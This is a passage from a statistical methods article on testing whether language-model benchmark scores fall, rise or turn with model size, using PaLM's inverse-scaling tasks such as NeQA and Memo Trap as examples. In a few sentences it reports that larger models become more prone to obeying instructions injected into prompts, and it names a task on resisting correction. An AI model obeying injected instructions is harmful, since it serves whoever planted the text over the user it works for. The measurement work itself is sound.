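So the equality test rejects equality in favour of an unbroken decline, and the order test then rejects the unbroken decline. These results are compatible because rejecting equality does not show that the alternative is true. T_equality measures only how much better a declining curve fits than a flat line, not how well the declining curve fits the data. The flat line misses the data by 22.3 on the likelihood-ratio scale, and the best declining curve reduces this to 8.5, which is a large improvement but still a poor fit. The simplest reading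 of the two results is that both hypotheses are false.

Nearly all of the remaining misfit comes from the last step. The 33 extra correct answers at 540B contribute 8.1 of the 8.5, and the 8 extra at 8B contribute the other 0.4.

The evidence against an unbroken decline (p = 0.017) is weaker than the evidence against equality (p = 0.0005). Multiplying by eleven to correct for the eleven prize tasks raises these p-values to 0.18 and 0.005. However, 0.017 is the p-value for the least favourable case. If the true curve had two flat pairs with a clear drop between them, like the fitted one, the probability of a T_order of 8.5 or more would be only about 0.005. The method of Al Mohamad and colleagues gives a p-value of 0.014.

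### Why a large p-value does not establish monotonicity

Redefine's scores fall at every step on PaLM, so the non-increasing fit equals the scores, T_order is 0 and p is 1. The result would be the same with ten questions or ten thousand. The p-value gives no evidence against an unbroken decline, but it doesn't measure the test's power to detect a departure from one.

With only 100 questions per model, the same four percentages in the NeQA row would give a T_order of 2.8 and a p of 0.24, so the test would not reject a monotone curve. A researcher could correctly report that the decline is "consistent with monotone inverse scaling", but the same data would also be consistent with a recovery of 11 points at the largest size.

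Another version of NeQA shows why it is useful that the test tolerates small dips. Wei and colleagues also gave PaLM one worked example with step-by-step reasoning before each question. Accuracy was then 53.7, 52.7, 69.3 and 89.0 per cent in order of model size, which they label positive scaling. Strictly, the label is wrong, because the 8B model got 158 answers right and the 1B model got 161. But the order test for an unbroken rise gives a p of about 0.90, so a drop of three answers is no reason to withdraw the label. The result also doesn't show that accuracy rises from 1B to 8B. Both models are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the data are about equally compatible with a small rise and a small fall between them.

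A claim of monotone scaling therefore needs positive support, and there are at least two ways to look for it.

### Requiring every step to go the right way

The most direct approach makes "every step is a fall" the alternative hypothesis rather than the null. The null hypothesis is then that at least one step is not a fall. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5 per cent level compares each model with the next larger one, and the null is rejected only if every comparison is significant. Colombi and Forcina trace this approach to a 1980 paper by Sasabuchi.

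The *all-steps test* needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many models there are. If some step is not a fall, that step passes its own test at most 5 per cent of the time. A false claim of monotone decline requires every step to pass, so it also happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

The all-steps test has very low power. If four models have true accuracies of 50, 45, 40 and 35 per cent and each answers 300 questions, a one-sided trend test detects the overall decline about 99 per cent of the time, but the all-steps test succeeds about 0.4 per cent of the time. Each step has roughly a one-in-three chance of being significant. If the second model happens to score low, the first fall looks bigger but the next one looks smaller, so neighbouring steps are less likely to be significant together. Each model would have to answer about 1,900 questions for the test to reach 80 per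 cent power. Colombi and Forcina acknowledge that the approach gives full protection against false claims of order, but say that it has very serious drawbacks.

The all-steps test also requires more than inverse scaling does. A curve that falls, stays level and falls again counts as inverse scaling, but the test can't confirm it, because no amount of data will make a level step a significant fall. One could instead test whether every step rises by less than some margin, such as 2 percentage points. A level step could pass that test, but the result would no longer depend on order alone, because the margin limits the size of a change.

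NeQA fails the all-steps test because two of its three steps go up. The version with step-by-step reasoning also fails, because its first step is a slight fall.

### Bayes factors for an order

A *Bayes factor* is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. To calculate one for an order, start with an unrestricted model, which puts a prior distribution on the four accuracies. The order hypothesis uses the same prior but keeps only the accuracies that satisfy the inequalities. Bayes' theorem then gives

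Bayes factor = P(order | data) / P(order),

where both probabilities come from the unrestricted model. The data support the order if they make it more probable than it was before.

A prior is *exchangeable* if relabelling the language models leaves it unchanged. With four language models, such a prior gives each of the 24 full orders a probability of 1/24. The posterior probability of an order can't exceed 1, so its Bayes factor against the unrestricted model can't exceed 24, even with perfect data. The limit is 6 for three language models and 120 for five. It exists because the unrestricted model includes the order as a special case, so it also predicts ordered data some of the time.

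The Bayes factor for the order has no ceiling when the order is compared with its complement, the claim that at least one inequality fails. If the posterior probability of the order is 0.96, its Bayes factor is 23 relative to the unrestricted model and 552 relative to the complement. A report of a Bayes factor should therefore state which hypothesis the order was compared with.

With independent uniform priors on the four accuracies, three rows of scores on 300 questions give the following results:

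| Scores (per cent) | Order | Posterior probability | Bayes factor against the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.7, 46.3, 29.0, 40.0 (NeQA) | Decline | 0.0006 | 0.014 |
| 53.7, 52.7, 69.3, 89.0 (NeQA with reasoning) | Rise | 0.40 | 10 |
| 50, 45, 40, 35 (invented) | Decline | 0.69 | 17 |

For NeQA, the data are about 70 times less probable under an unbroken decline than under the unrestricted model. Neither of the other two rows passes the all-steps test, but the Bayes factors still clearly favor the order in both. The Bayes factor for the version with reasoning reaches 10 mainly because the two larger steps are beyond doubt, and is no higher because the order of the two smallest models is unclear.

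A Bayes factor of 10 can thus go with a 60 per cent posterior probability that the order is false, because the factor measures how far the data have moved the probability from its low starting point of 1/24. Ties are also a problem here, because a continuous prior gives exact equality a probability of zero. If two neighbouring models really are equal, their estimated order remains a matter of chance and the posterior probability never settles. To allow for ties, a researcher has to give them their own prior probability, and the result will depend on that choice.

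### When the equality test favours a false order

A researcher who ran only the equality test on the NeQA results would be misled. A p-value of 0.0005 "in favour of an unbroken decline" looks like strong support for a pattern that the same data contradict. Statisticians have long known about this problem, and according to Colombi and Forcina, some used it to argue against using p-values for such questions at all.

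Davidov (2026), in *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference*, calls it a *Type III error* when a test rejects the null hypothesis in favour of the alternative although neither is true, and works out when this happens. If a monotone curve fitted to the true accuracies is not flat, the probability that the equality test rejects approaches 1 as the sample grows, whether or not the true accuracies are monotone. For example, if three models have true accuracies of 60, 40 and 50 per cent, the non-increasing fit is 60, 45 and 45, so the test becomes almost certain to favour an unbroken decline as questions are added.

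Modus Tollens is an extreme example, because the equality test supports both a decline and a rise. PaLM's accuracy collapses at 8B and then partly recovers. T_equality is about 1,600 for a decline and about 240 for a rise, for which the fitted accuracies are 50.0, 50.0, 57.7 and 76.0 per cent. Both p-values are effectively zero. A paper could report either result as "highly significant evidence" of monotone scaling, and only the order test would show that both claims are false.

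Correlated scores can produce even stranger results. Davidov re-examines an example that Silvapulle published in 1997, in which five pairs of measurements average −3 and −2. The null hypothesis is that both true means are zero, and the alternative is that neither is negative and at least one is positive. Both averages are negative, but the likelihood-ratio test rejects the null hypothesis in favour of the alternative, with a p below 0.001. This happens because the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9. If both means were zero, an average of −3 on the first measurement would make about −2.7 the most likely average for the second. The observed −2 is 3.6 standard deviations higher, which fits better with a positive mean for the second measurement. Scores from models that answered the same questions are also correlated, so the same problem could arise when comparing them.

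Defenders of the equality test usually say that researchers should use it only when they already know that any effect would follow the assumed order. The investigators in the drug trial expected success to increase with the dose. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming an order when testing how honesty or refusal changes with model size, because the order is what is in dispute.

### Safe tests

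Davidov's remedy is to make the order test a precondition. A *safe test* is one whose probability of a Type III error goes to zero as the sample grows. His version first runs the order test at a chosen level γ. If the order test does not reject, the data receive a "certificate of validity", and the equality test at level α decides the matter. There are four possible outcomes:

| Order test | Equality test | Conclusion |
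|---|---|---|
| Does not reject | Rejects | Reject equality in favour of the order |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Do not reject equality |
| Rejects | Rejects | Probable Type III error; reconsider the assumptions |
| Rejects | Does not reject | Do not reject equality; reconsider the assumptions |

Because the procedure rejects less often than the equality test alone, its threshold can be slightly lower. Davidov calculates this threshold from the joint distribution of the two statistics. Conditional on the number of levels in the fit, the statistics are independent chi-squares, so their joint distribution is a mixture with the same weights as before.

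He illustrates the method with two small tables that compare a treatment group with a control group on outcomes graded worse, same or better. He asks whether the treatment group stochastically dominates the control group, and the same question arises for graded honesty marks.

| | Control: worse, same, better | Treatment: worse, same, better | p, equality test | p, order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
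| Table A | 5, 11, 1 | 3, 8, 4 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Table B | 0, 16, 1 | 8, 3, 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In Table B, treatment produced more of the best outcomes but also all of the worst ones, so neither group dominates. The equality test nevertheless rejects equality in favour of dominance for Table B, but not for Table A, where the data do point towards dominance. The safe test does not certify dominance for Table B. For Table A, it finds no violation of the order, but there is too little data to reject equality. Doubling every count would lower the p-value for equality to 0.03.

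Davidov's simulations use a simpler problem with two means. In one setting where the claimed order was false, the ordinary test favoured it in 95.5 per cent of samples of 50, while the safe test with γ = 0.05 favoured it in 4.3 per cent. In another false setting, the rates were 99.9 per cent for the ordinary test and 75.2 per cent for the safe test, so the protection can be weak when the violation is small. When the order was true, the safe test lost at most about 2 percentage points of power at this γ.

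The idea of combining the two statistics predates Davidov's test. In 2014, Colombi and Forcina proposed several procedures that conclude in favor of equality, the order or neither, and they credit a similar method to a 1999 paper on economic inequality. One of their procedures is almost the same as Davidov's. Another has a setting that makes it harder to accept a false order, but this also makes the procedure retain equality more often when neither hypothesis is true. Davidov adds a formal definition of safety and a proof that his test satisfies it.

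On NeQA the result depends on γ. With γ = 0.05, the order test's p-value of 0.017 is below the threshold, so the data do not receive the certificate and a Type III error is probable. With γ = 0.01, the data receive the certificate, and the safe test rejects equality in favour of an unbroken decline. Davidov considers it coherent to choose a γ below α, because rejecting both hypotheses should take stronger evidence than rejecting equality alone. He also allows a larger γ where a false claim of order would do serious harm, and leaves the best choice as an open problem. For a claim that a safety-relevant behaviour changes in one direction, γ = 0.05 seems the better default.

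The safe test is safe only in large samples. A certificate means only that the order test failed to reject, and with few questions it usually fails to reject. With 300 questions each and γ = 0.05, the earlier four models with true accuracies of 80, 60, 35 and 40 per cent receive a certificate in about 89 per cent of samples. The equality test then almost always rejects, so the safe test would falsely indicate an unbroken decline at nearly the same rate. Getting that rate below 5 per cent would take about 3,200 questions per model.

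## Does the curve turn?

For PaLM on NeQA, the order test rejects an unbroken decline in accuracy with model size and, much more firmly, an unbroken rise. True accuracy therefore probably rises at one step in size and falls at another, but the two rejections don't show which comes first. A claim of U-shaped scaling requires evidence of a fall followed by a rise, and several popular tests check for something weaker.

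### Curvature without a turn

Outside machine learning, researchers usually test for a U shape with a quadratic regression. They fit the curve s = a + bx + cx², where x is the position on the horizontal axis, and conclude that the relation is U-shaped if c is significantly above zero. Many also check that the lowest point of the fitted curve lies within the range of the data.

But c measures curvature, and a curve can bend without turning. PaLM's accuracy on Redefine falls with each increase in model size. Yet with equally spaced sizes and 1,244 questions per model, c is significantly negative (p ≈ 0.03), the usual evidence for an inverted U. Converting the four accuracies to log-odds raises p to about 0.10.

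In that case the turning point of the fitted curve lies outside the range of sizes, so the second check would catch the mistake. But the turning point can also fall inside the range, and then the check misses it. In the earlier example, the per-token accuracy of five models rises in equal steps, and their accuracies on ten-token answers are 0.1, 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 per cent. The best-fitting quadratic through these has its lowest point close to the second model, and its fitted values for the first two models are 1.5 and −1.9 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the regression would report a U, although accuracy rises at every step. On the per-token scale the five scores lie on a straight line, so c is exactly zero.

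A quadratic can also miss a real turn. With four equally spaced sizes, c compares the two end models with the two middle ones. On NeQA, the end models have 251 correct answers and the middle models have 226, and p is about 0.14. In the middle total, the high score at 8B offsets most of the low score at 62B.

### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, criticised the quadratic test in economics and proposed a stricter one, based on a 1980 result by Sasabuchi. They still fit a curve, but test its slope at both ends of the data. The null hypothesis is that the curve is not falling at the left end or not rising at the right end. The test rejects this only if the slope is significantly negative at the left end and significantly positive at the right.

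This is an *intersection–union test*. Its p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, and it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, like the all-steps test for a monotone decline.

Their example is the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In data on 29 countries, the coefficients b and c have absolute t-values of 2.77 and 2.89. The fitted curve peaks near the rich end of the data, and its slope at that end has a t-value of only 1.85, for a one-sided p of about 0.03. The inverted U is therefore still significant, but less so than in the usual test. An equivalent check at the 5 per cent level is whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely within the range of the data.

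The test relies on the fitted curve having the right form. On the five ten-token accuracies, the fitted slope is about −7 points per step at the smallest model and +23 at the largest. With 300 questions per model, the slope at the smallest model is about five standard errors below zero, so the test would nearly always find a U that does not exist. A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem by itself because, as Lind and Mehlum note, it can have the right slopes at both ends and still turn several times in between.

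### Two lines instead of one curve

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, made this objection to all tests based on a quadratic and proposed fitting two straight lines, one to the low values of x and one to the high values. The data support a U if the slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. Each slope measures the average change over its part of the axis, even though a straight line is the wrong model for most data. If the true curve never falls, neither average can be negative, so only noise can produce a U.

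The difficult part is choosing where to divide the data. According to the documentation of the R function *twolines*, the procedure first fits a smooth curve and finds its most extreme interior value. It then moves the breakpoint from that value using a rule Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood", which strengthens the weaker line and weakens the stronger one. In his simulations, this rule gave the most power, while placing the breakpoint at the turning point of a fitted quadratic gave the least.

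In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) applied the two-lines test to a study that reported an inverted U between workers' use of AI and supervisors' ratings of their creativity. The quadratic term was significant, but the two-lines test gave a p of 0.81. A quadratic cannot level off, so a steep rise at one end forces it to come down at the other. About 38 per cent of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale of AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10 per cent were near the top. When Simonsohn removed the workers at the bottom, the apparent decline at the top disappeared, although the data there had not changed.

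The two-lines test also had a flaw. Yair Heller constructed an example in which it found a false U about 20 per cent of the time because the data were noisier in one part than in the other. Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise. The correction matters for accuracies, which are noisiest near 50 per cent. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who forwarded Heller's example, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) that he didn't accept the framework of hypothesis tests and error rates that both men were using. His doubt applies to every test in this section. A plot with error bars conveys more than a label, but researchers who publish the label "U-shaped" are making a yes-or-no claim, which has an error rate even if they don't calculate it.

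Another common complaint is that the two lines need not meet. Simonsohn replies that forcing them to meet would let the data in one part influence the slope in the other, which can produce many false positives. With only four model sizes, however, a fall can go undetected in the gap between the lines. If the first line covers 1B and 8B and the second covers 62B and 540B, both lines rise on NeQA, and neither includes the fall of 52 correct answers between 8B and 62B. Both lines therefore have to include the model at the turning point.

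### The Mack–Wolfe test

The Mack–Wolfe test of 1981 extends the Jonckheere–Terpstra test to curves that turn. It was originally used for *umbrella* patterns, which rise to a peak and then fall. In toxicology, for example, a chemical may cause more mutations in bacteria as the dose increases, until the dose is high enough to kill them. The test also works for U-shaped curves if the scores are reversed.

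For a U with its lowest point at size m, the statistic counts the comparisons that go the expected way on each side:

A_m = Σ (nᵢnⱼ − Uᵢⱼ) + Σ Uᵢⱼ,

where the first sum is over pairs with i < j ≤ m and the second is over pairs with m ≤ i < j. As before, Uᵢⱼ counts the comparisons that the larger model wins. Pairs with one model on each side of m do not enter, because a U makes no prediction about them.

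*Umbrella Tests for one-way layouts* gives an example with 26 measurements of the metabolic rate of deer, taken over six two-month periods. When the test assumes a peak in the fourth period, 157 of 171 comparisons go the expected way. Chance would give 85.5 on average, so z is 4.2. An ordinary trend test on the same data gives a z of only 0.6 in absolute size. However, a significant result for a chosen peak doesn't establish where the peak is, because the test is also significant for a peak in the third period, with a z of 3.8, and in the fifth, with a z of 2.4.

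If the researcher does not know the turning point in advance, one version of the test takes the highest z over all candidate turning points and compares it with the highest z in randomly reshuffled data. For the deer, only 4 of 100,000 reshuffles reached 4.2. For NeQA, a U with its lowest point at 62B has a z of 3.8, and one with its lowest point at 8B has a z of −1.4. Putting the lowest point at either end gives an ordinary trend test, with a z of 2.2 for a decline and −2.2 for a rise. The p-value for the highest z, 3.8, is only about 0.0003 even after it is multiplied by four to account for the four candidates.

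This p-value is much too favourable to the U, because the null hypothesis is that all models are equal. *Mack-Wolfe Test for Umbrella Alternatives*, the documentation of an R function, states the alternative as a rise followed by a fall "with at least one strict inequality", so a curve that only rises also counts as an umbrella. If someone tested Redefine for a U with its lowest point at 62B, z would be 3.3, because the three comparisons before the supposed turn outweigh the one after it, even though accuracy falls more from 62B to 540B than at any other step. Estimating the turning point would prevent this particular error, since z is far higher for a decline that continues to 540B.

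Tests also lose power when they have to estimate the turning point. Chen and Wolfe (1993), in *Nonparametric Procedures for Comparing Umbrella Pattern Treatment Effects with a Control*, studied tests of whether any dose of a drug works better than no drug. Their test that assumed an umbrella pattern had excellent power when they placed the peak correctly. When they had to estimate the peak and the groups were of equal size, the test became equivalent to one that ignores the pattern.

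### Monotone fits with one turning point

Isotonic regression can also allow one turn. For each way of splitting the models into smaller and larger ones, the analyst fits a non-increasing curve to the smaller models and a non-decreasing curve to the larger ones. The two pieces together always form a U, though it may be flat or monotone, and the best split is the one with the smallest misfit.

The table shows the best fit of each shape to NeQA. The misfit is the likelihood-ratio distance from the observed counts of 131, 139, 87 and 120.

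| Shape | Fitted correct answers | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 119.25 at every size | 22.3 |
| Unbroken rise | 119, 119, 119, 120 | 22.3 |
| Unbroken decline | 135, 135, 103.5, 103.5 | 8.5 |
| Inverted U | 131, 139, 103.5, 103.5 | 8.1 |
| U | 135, 135, 87, 120 | 0.4 |

The U fits almost perfectly. All of its misfit comes from the 8 extra correct answers at 8B, so there is no reason in these data to prefer a zigzag to a U. But the drop in misfit from 8.5 to 0.4 isn't a fair test of whether the curve turns, because the U includes every unbroken decline as a special case and the algorithm used the same scores to choose the turning point.

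For a given turning point, minimising squared error and maximising the likelihood still give the same fit to a row of accuracies, but they can lead to different choices of turning point.

The methods differ in whether a monotone curve can pass them and in whether they depend on the scale of the score:

| Method | Can a monotone curve pass, even with unlimited data? | Can a monotone rescaling change the result? |
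|---|---|---|
| Quadratic term | Yes | Yes |
| Lind and Mehlum's test on a quadratic | Yes, unless the true curve is quadratic | Yes |
| Two lines | No | Yes |
| Mack–Wolfe | Yes | No |
| One-turn fit by least squares | Not a test | Yes |
| One-turn fit by likelihood, yes/no outcomes | Not a test | No |

None of them is both safe against monotone curves and independent of the scale. For yes/no outcomes, a simpler test has both properties.

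### A turn test for the NeQA row

The simpler test applies the intersection–union idea directly to the counts of correct answers:

1. Choose a middle size m.
2. Test whether the smaller models, taken together, have a higher share of correct answers than model m.
3. Test whether the larger models, taken together, also have a higher share than model m.
4. Take the larger of the two one-sided p-values, and multiply it by the number of middle sizes that could have been the turning point.

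If the smaller models do better than model m on average, at least one of them must do better than it, so passing both tests is evidence of a fall and a later rise. The tests don't require fitting a curve, and they use only the order of the models by size.

On NeQA, the 1B and 8B models together got 270 of 600 questions right and the 62B model got 87 of 300, a fall with a z of 4.6. The largest model got 120 right, and this rise from 87 has a z of 2.8 and a one-sided p of 0.0023. A turn requires both a fall and a rise, so the test uses the p-value of the weaker change, the rise. The 8B model doesn't qualify as a turning point because it scored higher than the 1B model, but it still counts as one of two candidates. Correcting for both doubles the p-value to 0.0046, if the four samples are independent.

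That is good evidence of a turn if the reader was interested in NeQA from the start. If the reader picked it out of eleven tasks, multiplying the p-value by eleven gives 0.051, or 0.048 with separate variances for the two models instead of a pooled one. These values fall on either side of 0.05, so a conclusion in either direction depends on the choice of variance and is not secure.

### The labels in the PaLM table

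Wei and colleagues define U-shaped scaling as a decrease up to a certain size followed by an increase, but set no minimum size for the increase. Three of their four inverse-scaling tasks end with an improvement. On Into the Unknown, accuracy rises from 36.0 to 36.7 per cent at the last step, which is about 13 more correct answers out of 1,824 (one-sided p of about 0.33). On Pattern Matching Suppression, the final rise from 0.0 to 0.1 per cent is one or two answers. It is sensible to ignore rises as small as these two.

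The label for Prompt Injection is harder to defend. Its loss rises from 0.3 to 1.8 and then 2.2 before falling to 1.7, so the 540B model does better than the 8B model. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 74, 17, 11 and 18 per cent for the correct continuation. Wei and colleagues published no margin of error for the losses. But the task has 1,000 examples, so the final improvement would remain statistically significant after correcting for two turning points and eleven tasks if the losses on individual examples had a standard deviation below about 3.9. That seems likely with average losses near 2, in which case the label should be U-shaped.

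McKenzie and colleagues describe scaling on the same task as an inverted U. In the many model families they tested, the smallest models can't follow the pattern in the prompt, somewhat larger ones can, and still larger ones start to obey the injected instruction. PaLM's four sizes do not show the first stage. Scaling on the same task can thus be inverse, U-shaped or an inverted U, depending on which sizes someone tests.

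Under a consistent rule, a task would count as U-shaped if it passes the turn test, and as an inverted U if it passes the same test with the scores reversed. A task that passes neither would count as inverse if a trend test finds a significant fall with size, positive if it finds a significant rise, and unclear otherwise. A task that passes both has more than one turn. With corrections for two middle sizes and eleven tasks, each part of the turn test needs a z of at least 2.84. For each task, the table gives the middle size at which the scores come closest to a U, and a negative z means that the scores changed in the wrong direction for a U.

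| Task | Middle size | z, fall | z, rise | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 62B | 4.6 | 2.83 | Unclear |
| Memo Trap | 62B | 6.7 | 4.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 8B | 50 | 39 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 62B | 31 | 68 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 8B | 7.1 | 13 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 8B | 32 | 12 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | 62B | 5.9 | 1.0 to 1.4 | Inverse |
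| Into the Unknown | 62B | 9.8 | 0.4 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 62B | 6.9 | −6.3 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 62B | −7.4 | 22 | Positive |
| Prompt Injection | 62B | – | – | Probably U-shaped |

Nine of the eleven labels stay the same. NeQA narrowly misses the threshold, and its downward trend is also not significant after correction for the eleven tasks, so the rule labels it unclear even though the four models clearly differ. Without that correction, the rule would label it U-shaped.

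McKenzie and colleagues have a different reservation, which is that PaLM's larger models still do worse than its small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The same is true of Modus Tollens, where accuracy starts at 100 per cent, falls to zero and recovers to 76. These curves are still U-shaped, since a U need not return to its starting height. But for anyone deciding whether to rely on a larger model, how it compares with the smallest one may matter more than whether the curve turns. Of the six tasks labelled U-shaped in the PaLM table, the 540B model beats the 1B model only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

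### When the turn depends on the largest model

For NeQA, Memo Trap, Sig Figs and Prompt Injection, the whole rise comes from the 540B model. The tests above account for the uncertainty in its accuracy that comes from using a finite number of questions, but not for how much a second 540B model, trained separately in the same way, might differ from the first. They also can't separate the effect of size from anything else unusual about that model or its evaluation.

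Suppose that the true NeQA accuracies of separately trained models of the same size had a standard deviation of 4 points. This figure is invented, but differences that large would be enough to change the result. The standard error of the 11-point rise would increase from 3.9 to 6.9 points, and the one-sided p from 0.0023 to about 0.05, before any correction. Adding questions would not help much, because most of the uncertainty would come from having only one model of each size. A turn in the middle of the range is safer to infer when several larger models confirm it, as the 62B and 540B models do on Hindsight Neglect.

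Errors in the data are another reason for caution. Besides the swapped 62B results, Wei and colleagues report that an early version of their paper gave Redefine the wrong label in the experiments with one worked example, because the dataset the contest first released contained an error.

### Beyond the largest model

No test on the observed sizes can rule out a turn at a larger one. The likelihood depends only on the tested models' accuracies, p₁ to pₖ, so it is the same whether the next model would score 0 or 100 per cent. Asking more questions would estimate those accuracies more precisely but would not rule out a later turn. Extending the curve to larger models requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how sharply it can bend or an account of why performance changes.

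McKenzie and colleagues expect performance on tasks with a distractor to recover once models are capable enough to do the real task. They expect susceptibility to prompt injection to keep getting worse, unless training teaches models to distinguish instructions from other text. They also warn that a U-shaped curve could turn again. Within single training runs, they saw accuracy on Modus Tollens reverse several times at every model size.

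Their results for GPT-4 do not match the PaLM labels on two tasks. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM still showed inverse scaling. On Memo Trap, where PaLM's curve had turned upwards, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Neither result contradicts PaLM's curves, because GPT-4 belongs to a different family and its size is unknown. But extending those curves would have given the wrong forecast for GPT-4 on both tasks.

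## What counts as an observation, and how should the models be ordered?

Most of the p-values so far treat each answer as an observation, so they bear on whether PaLM's four models would probably still differ on a new set of similar questions. But someone who writes that honesty falls with size usually means that other models, trained separately, would show the same fall. That is a claim about a population of models, and asking the same four models more questions does little to support it.

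This is why NeQA's downward trend had a p-value of 0.025 when answers were the observations but 0.75 when models were. Both values are correct, because the first tests for a trend among these four particular models and the second tests for a trend with model size in general.

### What a few models can show

If size has no effect, every order of a family's scores is equally likely. The lowest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/6 for three models and 1/24 (about 0.042) for four, no matter how many questions the models answer.

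Testing several families together can give a smaller p-value than testing one family alone. Each family serves as a block, as each question does in Page's test, and the test reorders models only within a block. Two families of four have 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements, so if both are in perfect order, p is 1/576, or 0.0017. If one pair of neighbours in one family is out of order, p is 7/576, or 0.012. Ranking all eight models together would be a mistake, because a difference between two developers' training recipes could then look like an effect of size.

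Model families count as separate observations only if they have separate origins. If a developer trained one family on another's outputs, both may have the same flaw at the same size.

### Models that answer the same questions

All four PaLM models answered the same 300 NeQA questions. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for another, so part of the error cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. For two models with the same accuracy p and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the variance of the difference is

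2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n.

A correlation of 0.3 therefore cuts the variance by 30 per cent, and a test that treats the answers as independent understates the evidence. If every pair of PaLM models had this correlation, the z of the NeQA trend would change from −2.24 to −2.68, and its p from 0.025 to 0.007. An even smaller correlation, 0.01, would have changed NeQA's label from "unclear" to "U-shaped", because the rise at the last step had a z of 2.83 and the labelling rule required 2.84.

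On NeQA, though, the correlation could well be negative. A model that ignores every "not" is right exactly when it gets the original question wrong, while a model that takes the "not" into account is right when it knows the original answer. If the two know the same facts, each succeeds on the questions the other fails. With a correlation of −0.3, the z of the last rise would drop to about 2.5. The correlation can't be calculated from the published percentages, which is one reason *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models' scores.

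When the individual answers are available, *McNemar's test* can compare two models. It drops the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and checks whether each model got about half of the rest right. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a single random-effects model that includes the paired comparison as a special case.

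Dependence between questions has the opposite effect. Suppose 300 questions consist of 60 groups of five that share a text or a template, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of a model's score is then 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times as large as for independent questions, so the 300 questions give only as much information as 150 independent ones. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Correcting an error of that size would reduce a reported z of 3 to between 1.2 and 1.8.

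Dependence is harder to handle in isotonic regression. In *Inference for Monotone Functions Under Short and Long Range Dependence*, Bagchi, Banerjee and Stoev (2018) derive confidence intervals for monotone trends whose errors are correlated over time, as in temperature records. They note that the theory for dependent data is less developed than the theory for independent data. Their method needs a long series, so it doesn't apply to four models that share a set of questions.

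### Variation between training runs

Two models trained with the same recipe can score differently because the initial parameters and the order of the training data are random. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that repeating the training of large models to measure this variation is too expensive, and proposes using the spread in scores among the last few saved versions of one run instead. But these versions share nearly all their training, so their spread may miss some of the variation between runs.

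*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did repeat training, but only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Only the random seed changed between runs, yet the scores varied about twice as much as the sampling of 1,000 questions would explain. If the paper's sampling error of ±3.4 points is a 95 per cent margin, the standard deviation between runs was about 3.5 points. This is close to the invented 4 points used earlier for NeQA, although full training may vary more or less than fine-tuning.

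*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) calls the sampling of questions the dominant source of uncertainty and found standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds. But those seeds changed only how one finished model generated its answers, at a setting that makes generation almost deterministic. Interpreting an error bar "over three seeds" therefore requires knowing what the seeds changed.

Ignoring the variation between training runs overstates the evidence for an effect of size. Suppose size has no effect, but the accuracies of separately trained models vary around 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. With four models and 300 independent questions each, a trend test on the answers is significant at the 5 per cent level about 26 per cent of the time. With 3,000 questions each, this rises to about 67 per cent, because more questions make it easier to detect real differences between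 the models, including those unrelated to size.

### A procedure for both levels

A permutation test can respect both kinds of dependence if it moves whole models:

1. In each family, count the pairs in which the larger model scores higher and subtract the pairs in which it scores lower. Add up the results over all families.
2. Shuffle the sizes among the models within each family. Each model keeps all its answers.
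3. Repeat the count for every arrangement, or for many thousands of random ones.
4. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a total at least as extreme as the real one.

The test keeps each model's answers together, so it needs no assumption about how answers or questions are correlated. It does assume that the models in a family would be interchangeable if size had no effect. This assumption fails if, for example, small models vary more between training runs than large ones.

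The result applies to the questions in the benchmark. A two-level bootstrap can estimate how large the trend would be with other families and questions. Each round draws families with replacement, keeping every model size in each family, and draws groups of questions with replacement, using the same groups for every model. The spread of the trend over many rounds gives an interval, but the method needs more families than most studies have. With four families there are only 35 distinct draws, and with two families half of all draws contain the same family twice.

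### How 375 cases become 16

*On the Limits of Scale* illustrates how selection and multiple comparisons affect a claim about size. It covers 19 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from the Qwen3-VL (six sizes), InternVL3.5 (eight), Gemma 3 (three) and Molmo 2 (two) families. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, which are divided into subtasks such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. For every subtask with at least 20 questions, the study compared every pair of models within a family. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the smaller model had at least five more correct answers than the larger one.

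This rule flagged 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 per cent. The study then ran a one-sided McNemar test on each flagged case and corrected the p-values in two ways.

| Lead of the smaller model, in answers | Cases | p < 0.05, uncorrected | Significant, corrected for 375 tests | Significant, corrected for 10,434 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 183 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 76 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 11–15 | 68 | 49 | 16 | 0 |
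| 16–20 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| 21 or more | 16 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
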